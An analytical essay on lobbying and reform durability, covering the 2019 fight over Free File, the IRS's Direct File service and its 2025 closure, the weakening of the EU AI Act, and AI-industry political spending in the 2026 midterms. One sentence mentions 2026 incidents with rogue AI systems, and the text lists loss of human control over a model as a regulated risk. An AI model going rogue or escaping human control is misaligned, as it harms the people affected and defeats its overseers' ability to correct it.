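By early 2019 Intuit was close to making Free File permanent. In April the House passed the Taxpayer First Act, a popular bipartisan package of changes to the IRS. One provision would have written the Free File arrangement into law. Morris (2019), in *Both Democrats and Republicans Want to Ban the IRS...*, described it as making a government filing service illegal. The same text had appeared in an earlier industry-backed bill that failed. ProPublica's *Bill to Limit IRS Ability to Offer Free Tax Filing Service...* reported that Ron Wyden, a Democrat who sponsored the Senate version, suggested he had accepted the provision as part of a compromise with Republicans.

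ProPublica had drawn attention to the provision that month in *Congress Is About to Ban the Government From Offering Free Online Tax Filing*. Later stories covered the code that hid Free File from search engines and the students and military families who had paid for returns they could have filed free. The bill stalled in the Senate. About two months after the first story, congressional leaders agreed to remove the provision. Congress then passed the rest of the act, and President Trump signed it on 1 July, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Congress approves IRS reform bill, drops Free File language* (2019).

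This is better evidence of influence than most lobbying fights provide. The House passed the act with the provision, and a few weeks later both chambers passed it without, so a general loss of interest in IRS reform can't explain the change. The White House, the parties and Intuit's lobbyists were the same throughout. HuffPost also credited ProPublica's reporting. Similar provisions had failed before, and even without the reporting this one might have run into trouble in the Senate, but a bill with such wide support would probably have passed intact.

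Experts had criticised Free File for years, including in the advisory council's report only months earlier, without this effect. The reporters added proof that readers could easily understand, such as a line of code that hid a free service from the people entitled to it. Advocates could hardly have obtained such proof with a small lobbying budget, since ProPublica's reporters had spent months on the story and former employees had risked talking to them.

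The reporting also led the IRS to end its promise not to compete by the end of the year, which cleared the way for Direct File, the filing tool it later built. But stopping a ban didn't create a service or pay for one. By October 2019, Intuit's allies in the Senate had advanced another funding bill that would have barred the IRS from developing its own system.

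## Keeping what was won: Direct File and Europe's AI Act

The IRS dropped its promise not to compete with tax-software companies at the end of 2019. Just over four years later it opened Direct File, a free website where Americans with fairly simple finances could prepare a federal return and send it straight to the IRS. Supporters had won its adoption after two decades of trying. Direct File ran for two tax seasons, in 12 states in 2024 and 25 in 2025, and closed before the 2026 season.

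A reform is durable if it survives after the people who passed it have lost power. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared American reforms that lasted with others that unraveled, and argued that passing a law does little to make a reform last. In his account, a reform lasts when it changes who has something to lose, as users come to rely on it, it replaces the institutions that served the old policy, and people make investments that repeal would destroy.

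Airline deregulation did all of this. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, new low-fare airlines entered the market, and the older ones rebuilt their routes around hub airports. The tax reform of 1986 did much less. The committees that had written the old loopholes kept their power, lobbyists kept their clients, and Congress soon began adding new tax breaks.

One difficulty with the theory is that it's easy to call a reform well rooted once it has survived. Direct File is a useful test because some people said in advance what would save it. In March 2025, when the new administration was already hostile, Brookings' *The battle over Direct File and the future of free public tax filing* (2025) named mass adoption as the most plausible protection. About 30 million people could use the service that spring, but fewer than 300,000 did.

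### How Direct File came about

Officials did most of the work on Direct File, and for a long time they did it quietly. Zucker and Given (2026), who were both involved, describe in *The Future of Tax Filing* how the IRS had feared for years that if it built anything of its own, the companies would abandon Free File, the industry-run programme it relied on for free filing. Then H&R Block chose to leave Free File in 2020, and Intuit did the same in 2021. Free File lost about a million returns when Intuit left. Most of what the IRS had feared had now happened anyway, so the threat no longer held it back.

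Reformers got another opening in 2021, when Congress extended a child tax credit to families too poor to have filed before. These families needed a simple way to claim it, but the IRS's tool was in English only and hard to use on a phone. Advocates pressed the White House and the Treasury, which turned to Code for America, a nonprofit that built a better tool in a few months. Officials disliked depending on a nonprofit for a presidential priority, and groups that had campaigned for the credit began to care about tax filing.

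In November 2021 the White House and Treasury began formal discussions about a public filing tool without the IRS. Participants remember the reasons for excluding it differently, but some say they worried that the agency was close enough to the industry for the plan to leak. The first round stalled, and a second began in early 2022. That August the Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS $15 million to study the idea, and Congress never passed anything stronger. The IRS delivered its study in May 2023. The deputy Treasury secretary asked it to run a trial that day, according to TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax.

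An organised coalition appeared only after that decision. The Coalition for Free and Fair Filing's *Organizational sign-on letter to the IRS in support of Direct File* (2023) gave groups until 14 July to sign and thanked the IRS commissioner for a trial he had already announced. Its listed contacts worked for Public Citizen, Code for America, the Economic Security Project and the Center for the Study of Social Policy. The coalition can't have caused the trial, although some of its members had helped create the conditions for it in 2021.

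Zucker and Given think secrecy kept the industry from mobilising early but also made it harder to recruit states and outside supporters. It may also have delayed the project, because excluding the IRS from the first discussions caused trouble later. Internal talks began in 2021, and the public couldn't use the tool until March 2024.

### Two seasons

Direct File's builders started small because they remembered healthcare.gov, the Obama administration's insurance website, which opened to the whole country in 2013 and crashed within hours. A similar failure would have ended Direct File at once. So the first version handled only simple returns in a dozen states, and the team fixed problems as users found them.

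| | 2024 season | 2025 season |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 25 |
| Taxpayers eligible | 19 million | 32 million |
| Registered | 423,000 | 751,000 |
| Returns the IRS accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Submissions rejected for errors | 27% | 12% |

In May 2024 the IRS announced that Direct File would be permanent. But a Treasury secretary had started the service and no law required the IRS to run it, so a later secretary could stop it.

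Direct File ended in stages. In December 2024, 29 House Republicans asked Donald Trump and Elon Musk to abolish it on the first day of the new administration. In January, Scott Bessent, the incoming Treasury secretary, promised to keep it for that tax season but said nothing about the next. In February, Musk announced that he had "deleted" 18F, a government technology team that had helped develop Direct File, and some news outlets wrongly reported that Direct File had been shut down too. Fortune (2025) reported that staff were told in mid-March to stop work on the 2026 version.

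Congress acted later and did less. In May a House committee added the abolition of Direct File to the big tax and budget bill, according to Shaw (2025), in *GOP Moves to Kill Direct File Following Intuit's Lobbying Surge*. The version that became law in July only gave the Treasury $15 million, part of it for a report on replacing the service. The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) came out on 2 October and announced that the IRS would suspend the service. A month later the IRS emailed the 25 states that Direct File would not be available in 2026 and had no date for its return, according to Route Fifty's *Direct File won't happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025).

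### Did it cost too much?

The Treasury Department put the cost of the 2025 season at a minimum of $41 million, or $138 for each accepted return. The IRS had projected between $9 and $16 a return. On these figures Direct File looks like a badly run project, but the projections assumed at least five million users. They also follow a nearly exact pattern: for the simpler version of the service,

annual cost = $25 million + $7.86 × number of returns

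With the 296,531 returns that people actually filed, the formula gives about $27 million, or $92 a return. The IRS's projections for a version covering more kinds of income give about $127. (This stretches the formula far below the range the IRS planned for, so the results are rough.)

| Returns a year | Projected cost per return, simpler version | Projected cost per return, broader version |
|---|---|---|
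| 25 million | $8.85 | $9.96 |
| 10 million | $10.36 | $12.06 |
| 5 million | $12.86 | $15.58 |
| 296,531 (extrapolated) | about $92 | about $127 |

Most of the gap between $16 and $138 therefore comes from low take-up, which spread the service's large fixed cost over few people.

Direct File's defenders often cite a lower cost. Donald Moynihan, a scholar who interviewed more than 20 people who had worked on the project, puts the final year at $16 million in *What the death of Direct File tells us about state capacity*. TIGTA gives almost the same figure, $16.2 million, for the period from the start of the fiscal year in October 2024 to the end of May. The IRS had expected to spend $61.2 million, but it saved much of that because the March order to stop made most of the design contracts unnecessary and because it needed fewer staff to answer questions. The Treasury's $41 million is for a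 filing season, which probably includes work done before October. Both totals leave out most of the help Direct File got from lawyers, communications staff and other parts of the IRS.

Whether $138 is expensive depends on what users saved. Moynihan and Brookings both say the average American spends about $290 and 13 hours on a tax return. *The Direct File Act of 2026*, Warren and Sherman's (2026) summary of their bill to bring the service back, gives $160 and eight hours. The lower figure is probably closer for people with simple returns, but even that may be too high. An audit of the 2019 season found that among people who qualified for Free File but used commercial software or preparers instead, 20.4 million paid nothing and 14.1 million paid a fee. Some Direct File users would also have filed free elsewhere. In its second year, the service may therefore have cost the government more than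 it saved users in fees, not counting their time, though it would have been good value with five million users.

So the dispute is mainly about whether many more people would have used Direct File. The Treasury Department doubted this and cited a survey of 1,000 taxpayers by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Asked about a simple return, 48% said they would stay with their current software if it was free and had the same features, and only 15% chose Direct File. But another 37% chose a return the IRS had already filled in, so a small majority preferred one of the two government options. When the same people imagined a complicated return and software that cost $80, 70% chose Direct File.

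In user surveys from Direct File's first year, 90% of respondents rated the service excellent or above average. The Treasury Department objected, fairly, that these surveys reached only people who had finished filing through it. In the second season, 59% of those who registered never filed through Direct File, according to TIGTA. Some learned they didn't qualify, and some hit technical problems. Nobody knows how many preferred another option, because the IRS didn't survey them.

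Managers told the inspectors that use was lower than expected because of the false reports of closure and a lack of outreach. In a 2024 IRS survey, 19% of respondents had heard of the service. Moynihan adds that an administration that did nothing to promote Direct File was poorly placed to complain about take-up. After more than 20 years, the Treasury's preferred alternative, Free File, had 2.7 million users out of 98 million eligible people, or about 3%. Direct File reached about 1% of those eligible in its second year. If it had kept doubling each year, it would have overtaken Free File in number of users in 2029.

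### Why nobody could save it

Direct File had satisfied users, but not many, and each had little to lose. A person who saved $160 might be annoyed when it ended but had no more reason to organise than any other taxpayer. Free File survives with about 3% take-up because its main supporters are the companies, which have an agreement with the IRS that runs until October 2029.

Direct File also had a weak position within the IRS. A team member wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Direct File Is the Floor, Not the Ceiling* that the service stayed largely isolated there, "bolted onto existing systems". Most of the staff had joined within the past year and had little job protection. When they heard in spring 2025 that the IRS would dismiss recent hires, most of them quit.

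States had made the largest outside investments because taxpayers who finished a federal return could transfer their data to a state's own filing site. Twenty-five state tax agencies, some of them run by Republicans, had connected their systems or agreed to let their residents take part. But connecting cost a state little compared with what it would risk in a fight with the federal government.

An earlier start might have helped. *Reviving Direct File*, by Smith and Zucker, two founders of the 2023 coalition, argues that one year under a friendly administration was too little time for people to want to defend the service. But if Direct File had launched in 2022 and grown at the same rate, it would still have had only about 1.3 million users by the 2025 season, under 1% of all returns. Starting small protected the service from failing in public, but it also left few people who would miss it.

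### Lobbying or the election?

Lobbying alone did not stop Direct File. Intuit spent a company record of $3.72 million on federal lobbying in 2024, yet that year the IRS made the service permanent and doubled the number of states where it was available. If the Democrats had kept the White House, Direct File would almost certainly have opened again in 2026.

It is harder to say what a Republican administration would have done if the industry had not lobbied. The best evidence that lobbying mattered is the order of events in early 2025. Moynihan's interviewees told him that officials from DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting team, at first praised Direct File's staff and assured them that the project would continue. The officials then met representatives of the tax-preparation industry and changed their position. Moynihan (2026), in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, names Sam Corcos as the official who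 ordered the closure and says the order followed that meeting. However, Corcos's team may already have been leaning towards closure, and the people who described the change had lost their own project.

Moynihan also compares Direct File with online passport renewal and the student aid form. Both improved under Biden, no powerful industry opposed either, and Trump's officials kept both. This suggests that the administration was not simply undoing Biden's online services. But Zucker and Given report that many other plans to improve service at the IRS, which faced no opponent like TurboTax, lasted no longer than Direct File. The IRS lost more than a quarter of its staff after Trump took office. A small new service with unprotected employees might have disappeared in those cuts anyway.

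Republicans had their own objections to Direct File. Many distrusted the IRS and thought it should not prepare returns. A lobbyist for the industry told NOTUS that the service was "unnecessary, costly and unauthorized". The claim that it was unauthorized had some force, because Congress had funded a study and the IRS had built a website. Republican objections are hard to separate completely from industry lobbying, since the companies had spent 20 years giving Republicans arguments against public filing. Zucker and Given thought closure was inevitable after the November 2024 election, and that seems right. The change of government was the main cause, and lobbying probably made the closure quicker and more complete.

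More money for Direct File's backers could hardly have changed this. Intuit and H&R Block together spent more than $7 million on lobbying in 2025, on all issues. Direct File's backers also lobbied but spent far less, according to Bloomberg Government's *Direct File Lobbying Kept Up Despite Looming End* (2025). Even with an equal budget, they would have been asking officials who disliked the programme to keep a service that few voters had heard of.

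### Trying to bring it back

In March 2026 Democrats introduced the Direct File Act with the backing of 160 lawmakers (Office of Congressman Hoyer, *Hoyer, Warren, Sherman, 160 Lawmakers Introduce Direct File Act*). The bill would write the service into law and cancel any agreement that stops the government from offering one (BillTrack50, 2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a conservative group, still opposes the service and argued in *This Tax Day, Direct File Should Stay Dead* (2026) that the IRS should stick to processing returns. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes.

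A law would protect Direct File much better than a Treasury decision, because opponents would have to get a repeal through both chambers or persuade Congress to cut off the money. Cutting off the money is easier than repeal. An administration could also keep the service open without advertising it, much as California's ReadyReturn went on with very few users.

Smith and Zucker want the next sympathetic administration to relaunch Direct File within weeks, or within six months at most. That timeline is more realistic than it was in 2021, because the code is public and the builders have written down what they learned. States may be slower to return because the federal government has already withdrawn the service once, though the 2025 law does not forbid a relaunch. The industry won this round but did not get the permanent ban it had sought in 2019.

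### How rules weaken after they pass

A government can close a website in a day. Regulations are harder to remove, and opponents often do better by changing what the rules require in practice. A law might tell developers to test a model for serious risks without saying which tests count. Someone has to fill the gap, and there are several ways to do it:

- **Guidance.** The agency explains how it will read the law. Officials can narrow a duty here without touching the text that legislators voted for.
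- **Technical standards.** Committees of specialists write down in detail what compliance looks like. Their employers usually pay for their time.
- **Delay.** The duty stays in the law but starts later, and opponents can use the extra time to ask for changes.

This work is technical and can take years, which suits a company with a compliance department better than a charity with six employees.

Jason and Susan Yackee studied one part of this process in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). American agencies have to publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider them before issuing a final version. The Yackees examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001, few of which had attracted much public attention. They recorded whether each comment asked for more regulation or less, and whether the final rule had moved in that direction.

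Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and public-interest groups sent about 6%. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and did so more as the business share of the comments grew. The Yackees found no similar response to other commenters.

The study doesn't prove that business pressure caused the changes. Companies may know more about how a rule would work, and an agency that corrects a real mistake will look as if it gave in. Agencies may also respond to the quality of a comment, which counting requests for more or less regulation wouldn't measure. The rules were mostly obscure, so the result may not apply to well-known ones. Even so, the study describes the usual conditions for a technical AI rule a year or two after the law is signed. Because public-interest groups send so few comments, a small group that sends a detailed one may at least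 stand out.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has been weakened in all three ways since it became law in August 2024. It regulates AI mainly by how people use it, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the Act says little about how they should do this.

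The European Commission asked independent experts to set out the details in a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, from frontier developers to civil-society groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that follow it have a simpler way to show that they obey the law.

That made the code worth lobbying over. Meta and Google criticised the drafts in public, and in April 2025 the US government urged the Commission to abandon the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that the big developers got their own workshops with the experts in charge, while most other participants had far less access.

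The drafts did change. The March 2025 version moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list that developers could consider if they chose. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, named four risks that all signatories must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
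- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

It also told developers to look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights.

Groups worried about catastrophic risk did fairly well out of this, and groups worried about discrimination did worse. Safety advocates got a requirement into the code that outside experts evaluate the riskiest models. But a developer can skip this evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. How much the requirement achieves depends on how strictly the Commission interprets these exceptions.

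OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the law but must find another way to show that it does.

### Stopping the clock

In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause to the AI Act. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

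On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions had already written to oppose the package. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the AI part that set fixed dates for the high-risk rules to take effect.

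| Duty | Date in the original Act | Date in the May 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties begin | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models: Commission can impose fines | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

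The companies got 16 months on one set of duties, a year on another and nothing on the models themselves.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, which was true. The European standards bodies had been due to finish in 2025 and were running well over a year late, and companies can't easily comply with standards that don't exist. But companies also had a large part in writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that over half the members of the responsible committee worked for companies or consultancies. Even if no one stalled on purpose, the committee's slow work gave industry a good argument for postponement.

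It is hard to tell how much difference the lobbying made. The Commission refused the companies' request in July and changed its mind in the autumn, by which time the missing standards were harder to ignore. Washington was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules during a trade dispute. Without the companies' campaign, the Commission might have proposed a shorter delay, or issued temporary guidance instead.

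Patashnik's theory suggests why postponing a duty before it starts is especially useful to opponents. Some companies that have already hired auditors and redesigned their products will object if the government excuses competitors that haven't. Companies that make high-risk systems can now put off much of that spending until 2027, so fewer of them will have a reason to defend the rules against another delay. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and those that signed the code have already paid to set up the safety procedures it requires. They would still save money if the EU dropped the rules, but less than if it had done so before they started.

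## Public attention and the 2026 elections

Few people outside Brussels followed the standards committee whose slow work gave the EU a reason to postpone its rules for high-risk AI, and companies tend to do well when an issue gets little public attention. Political scientists call the amount of attention an issue gets its salience. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) argues that salience is the main explanation of when business wins.

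The book is about the rules on corporate control, such as who may take over a company, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers care a great deal about these rules, which voters rarely think about. Culpepper found that organised managers mostly got to write them, relying much more on their lobbying capacity and on legislators' deference than on campaign donations. The closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), states the general finding that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

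A legislator who knows little about takeover law has to ask somebody for advice, and managers know the most about it. Taking their advice is politically safe as long as voters aren't watching. Once newspapers cover the issue, an opponent can use that deference against the legislator in a campaign. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper adds that the public can follow only a few issues at a time, and that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention.

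Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, reached a related conclusion about the United States. Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, according to American Affairs. Even when companies united on an issue, they tended to lose in Congress unless the public agreed with them. Smith argues that this is because the issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most news coverage.

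Attention doesn't always hurt business. When Swiss voters considered a tax on inheritances, business associations said it would kill small firms. The press repeated the claim, which helped turn the public against the tax. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because journalists are more likely to cover an issue once business already faces serious opposition. Smith's finding applies only loosely to AI, where the industry is divided and Anthropic funds part of the campaign for stricter rules.

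### How General Motors made Ralph Nader famous

Road accidents killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965. The federal government regulated the safety of trains, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states, and carmakers blamed drivers and bad roads. Ralph Nader, a lawyer in his early thirties, thought the cars themselves were dangerous. He had worked part time for the Labor Department for $50 a day, and he advised a Senate subcommittee on road safety without pay.

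Senator Abraham Ribicoff, the subcommittee's chairman, had opened its hearings in March 1965, eight months before Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) reports that the book attracted little notice at first. But General Motors had hired private detectives to find something to discredit Nader. In February 1966, the day after he testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building and made a guard suspicious. The subcommittee's chief counsel told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed," according to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021).

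The head of General Motors, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised hearing in March. The book became a bestseller. Congress passed a law requiring federal safety standards for new cars, with no votes against it in either chamber, and President Johnson signed it in September.

Johnson had sent Congress his own proposal on 2 March, a week before General Motors admitted the investigation, so some law would probably have passed without the scandal. The publicity seems to have made the law stronger. Johnson's bill would have allowed the government to set standards, while the final law required it to do so and imposed deadlines. *Automotive News* called the result "much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months ago".

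Nader spent very little, but he had a sympathetic senator with staff and the power to call witnesses, and an opponent that blundered by hiring detectives to investigate him. Advocates can't plan on either. His subject was also easy to understand, because most Americans rode in cars and many knew someone who had been hurt in one. The worst harms that AI safety groups warn about have not happened. A run of incidents with rogue AI systems in 2026 made those harms easier to picture, but advocates did not arrange the incidents, just as Nader did not arrange for the detectives.

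### Agreeing, worrying and voting

In 2026, most people supported AI rules and worried about the problems they address, but mostly didn't base their votes on the issue. People who say the public is on their side may be referring to support for a policy, worry about the problem, or willingness to vote on it.

A 2025 Gallup poll cited by NOTUS found that 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. In September 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that 60% wanted the country to slow AI down to make it safe, even if China got ahead. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and respondents hadn't yet heard a well-funded campaign's claims about what a particular bill would do to prices or jobs.

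Worry about AI was also widespread. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and another in which 80% thought mass unemployment at least somewhat likely. The share of Americans very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

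Few people based their votes on AI. It ranked 22nd among voters' issues in September, about level with crime. In October, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI had driven 1% of votes, the lowest share of any issue he offered, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

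One per cent of voters could change the result only in a very close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race and 3,000 of them decide on AI alone. If three-quarters of those 3,000 choose the candidate who wants stricter rules, that candidate gains 1,500 votes on the opponent, or half a percentage point.

Politicians still acted as though AI could lose them votes. Senator Susan Collins and the Senate candidate Mike Rogers, both Republicans in tight races, broke with President Trump's dismissal of AI risks, and Rogers called for slower development. In Colorado, a committee that Trump had funded attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. In Culpepper's account, this expectation matters most because legislators respond to how closely they think voters are following an issue.

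In local ballot measures on data centres, voters decided a single issue and didn't have to weigh it against the economy or a war. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 votes. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

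These votes are better evidence of opposition to data centres than of support for AI safety rules. Opponents talked about electricity bills and water, and people in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". A duty to test frontier models wouldn't lower electricity bills. Such votes also tend to happen where residents have already organised, so 40 out of 41 probably overstates opposition in the country as a whole.

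### Two rich networks

The industry's main election network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges to press for light regulation and federal preemption. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Meta also funded its own super PACs in Texas and California and joined Google in backing another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

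Public First, the main network on the other side, had one large corporate donor. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 (WYSU, 2026), and its gifts had reached $40 million by September. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. This condition may matter less than it appears to, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for its other work and save other donors' gifts for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

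Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who founded Public First, told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public sentiment than $100 million and 15%. In the contest model's terms, he was treating public support as a head start. But his side turned out not to need much of a head start. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) puts industry-friendly groups' spending on candidates at just over $29 million by the end of October. Stan puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million. If the two counts cover the same kinds of spending, groups that wanted stricter rules accounted for well over half of the total.

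Newer committees also put money into the elections. By mid-October, Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million of spending. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Guardrails Alliance had raised another $1.65 million and spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

The safety side was not poor in these elections, so the results don't show whether a poor side can beat a rich one. They are some evidence of what money achieves when most of the public dislikes the cause it supports.

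Leading the Future's accounts are hard to follow. By mid-October, it and its affiliated committees had reported spending $28.4 million and still held more than $20 million. The total is far less than the $140 million it said it had raised. Pledges that donors never paid and advertising by its nonprofit may explain part of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays a finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

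### The most expensive primary

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June 2026. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, out of $50.7 million in all the year's primaries. Stan's total is slightly higher, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Public First's share would pay for a group with a $5 million annual budget for three years.

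Bores lost the year's largest AI contest, although his side spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had spent $8 million, and the seat still went to a candidate who wanted its donors regulated. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

One race can't show whether the attacks defeated him. Local loyalties could well have mostly settled the outcome that both networks were spending to influence. The attacks also gave some candidates something to campaign against. In Utah, the White House had pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He made the AI industry's election money an issue in his state Senate race and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

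### The retreat to safe seats

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. Some of that money went against the network's purpose, including $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored a bill for an emergency switch to shut down AI systems.

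Campaign-finance specialists told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. The committees also had trouble with donors. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected, and another large donor, Ron Conway, reportedly regretted giving at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

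The most the network spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the night as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those the safety side had supported, so their party evidently mattered more than their position on AI.

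Elon Musk's losses that night support the same conclusion. He put $474 million into the midterms, and about 98% of it went to losing candidates, according to an estimate in Wise (2026), *Elon Musk spent $400M on Republican super PACs during midterms*. Democrats won both houses, so most large spending on Republicans failed, regardless of what the donors wanted. Leading the Future and its allies had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

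### How to win nine races out of ten

The model for these committees was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. It built up a very large fund for the 2024 elections, attacked candidates who opposed the industry and rewarded allies in both parties. Crypto committees spent $130 million that year. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a leading critic of the industry, lost his seat, and it cited a 91% win rate across all its races.

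In 2026 it claimed about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated its races by how likely its candidate was to win anyway. (White's count differs from Fairshake's by a race or two.)

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was already the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

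Four-fifths of the races were safe, so

overall win rate = 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 56% = 91%

Fairshake could have advertised a win rate of 80% even if it had lost every competitive race. It won 56% of the 18 competitive races, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, and 18 races are too few to tell the difference. Its record was much worse when measured in dollars, because safe seats cost little to support. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

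The AI networks' records in the primaries had the same flaw. CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won ten of its eleven races, losing only Bores's. Two networks with opposite aims can both win more than 90% of the time only if they seldom oppose each other in the same race and usually back candidates who are already likely to win.

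Money given to a safe candidate can still help the donor, because the winner will vote on AI bills, remembers who helped and may take the donor's calls. But it can't change who wins the seat. Someone who reads a win rate quickly might think it did.

### Why the crypto model worked less well the second time

Brown ran again in 2026, for Ohio's other Senate seat, and won even though crypto committees spent $64 million to stop him. The industry had also opposed him in his earlier race, which he lost, so the national swing between the parties probably mattered more in both elections than Fairshake did. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $170.5 million of crypto spending over the whole cycle, including $125.5 million to help Republicans, who did badly that year.

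Crypto money did better in primaries. The committees spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it backing winners. Primary voters can't choose by party label and often know little about the candidates, so advertising can influence them more. Some expensive efforts still failed, including the $10.3 million spent against Juliana Stratton in Illinois, who won the Senate nomination and then the seat.

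The industry also got some of what it wanted from Congress after 2024, most notably the Genius Act, a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Its larger goal was the Clarity Act, a broad set of rules for crypto markets. White (2026) describes in *Issue 110* how that bill failed in the Senate in the autumn of 2026, far short of the 60 votes it needed. The vote came before the November defeats, when legislators still had good reason to fear a committee whose record seemed excellent.

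AI companies were copying a method that suited crypto better. Fairshake's 2024 advertisements mostly left crypto out and attacked candidates over other issues. This was a form of quiet politics, even though the advertisements were public, because it kept the industry's demands out of view. Leading the Future tried something similar, but voters already had opinions about AI, and opponents such as Andrews could answer an attack by naming who had paid for it.

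### Does the money still frighten legislators?

A committee can lose most of its close races and still get its way if legislators fear becoming its next target. White thinks that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from such fear, and that the 2026 results have reduced it. Chamon and Kaplan's model implies that a successful threat does not show up in spending records. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice.

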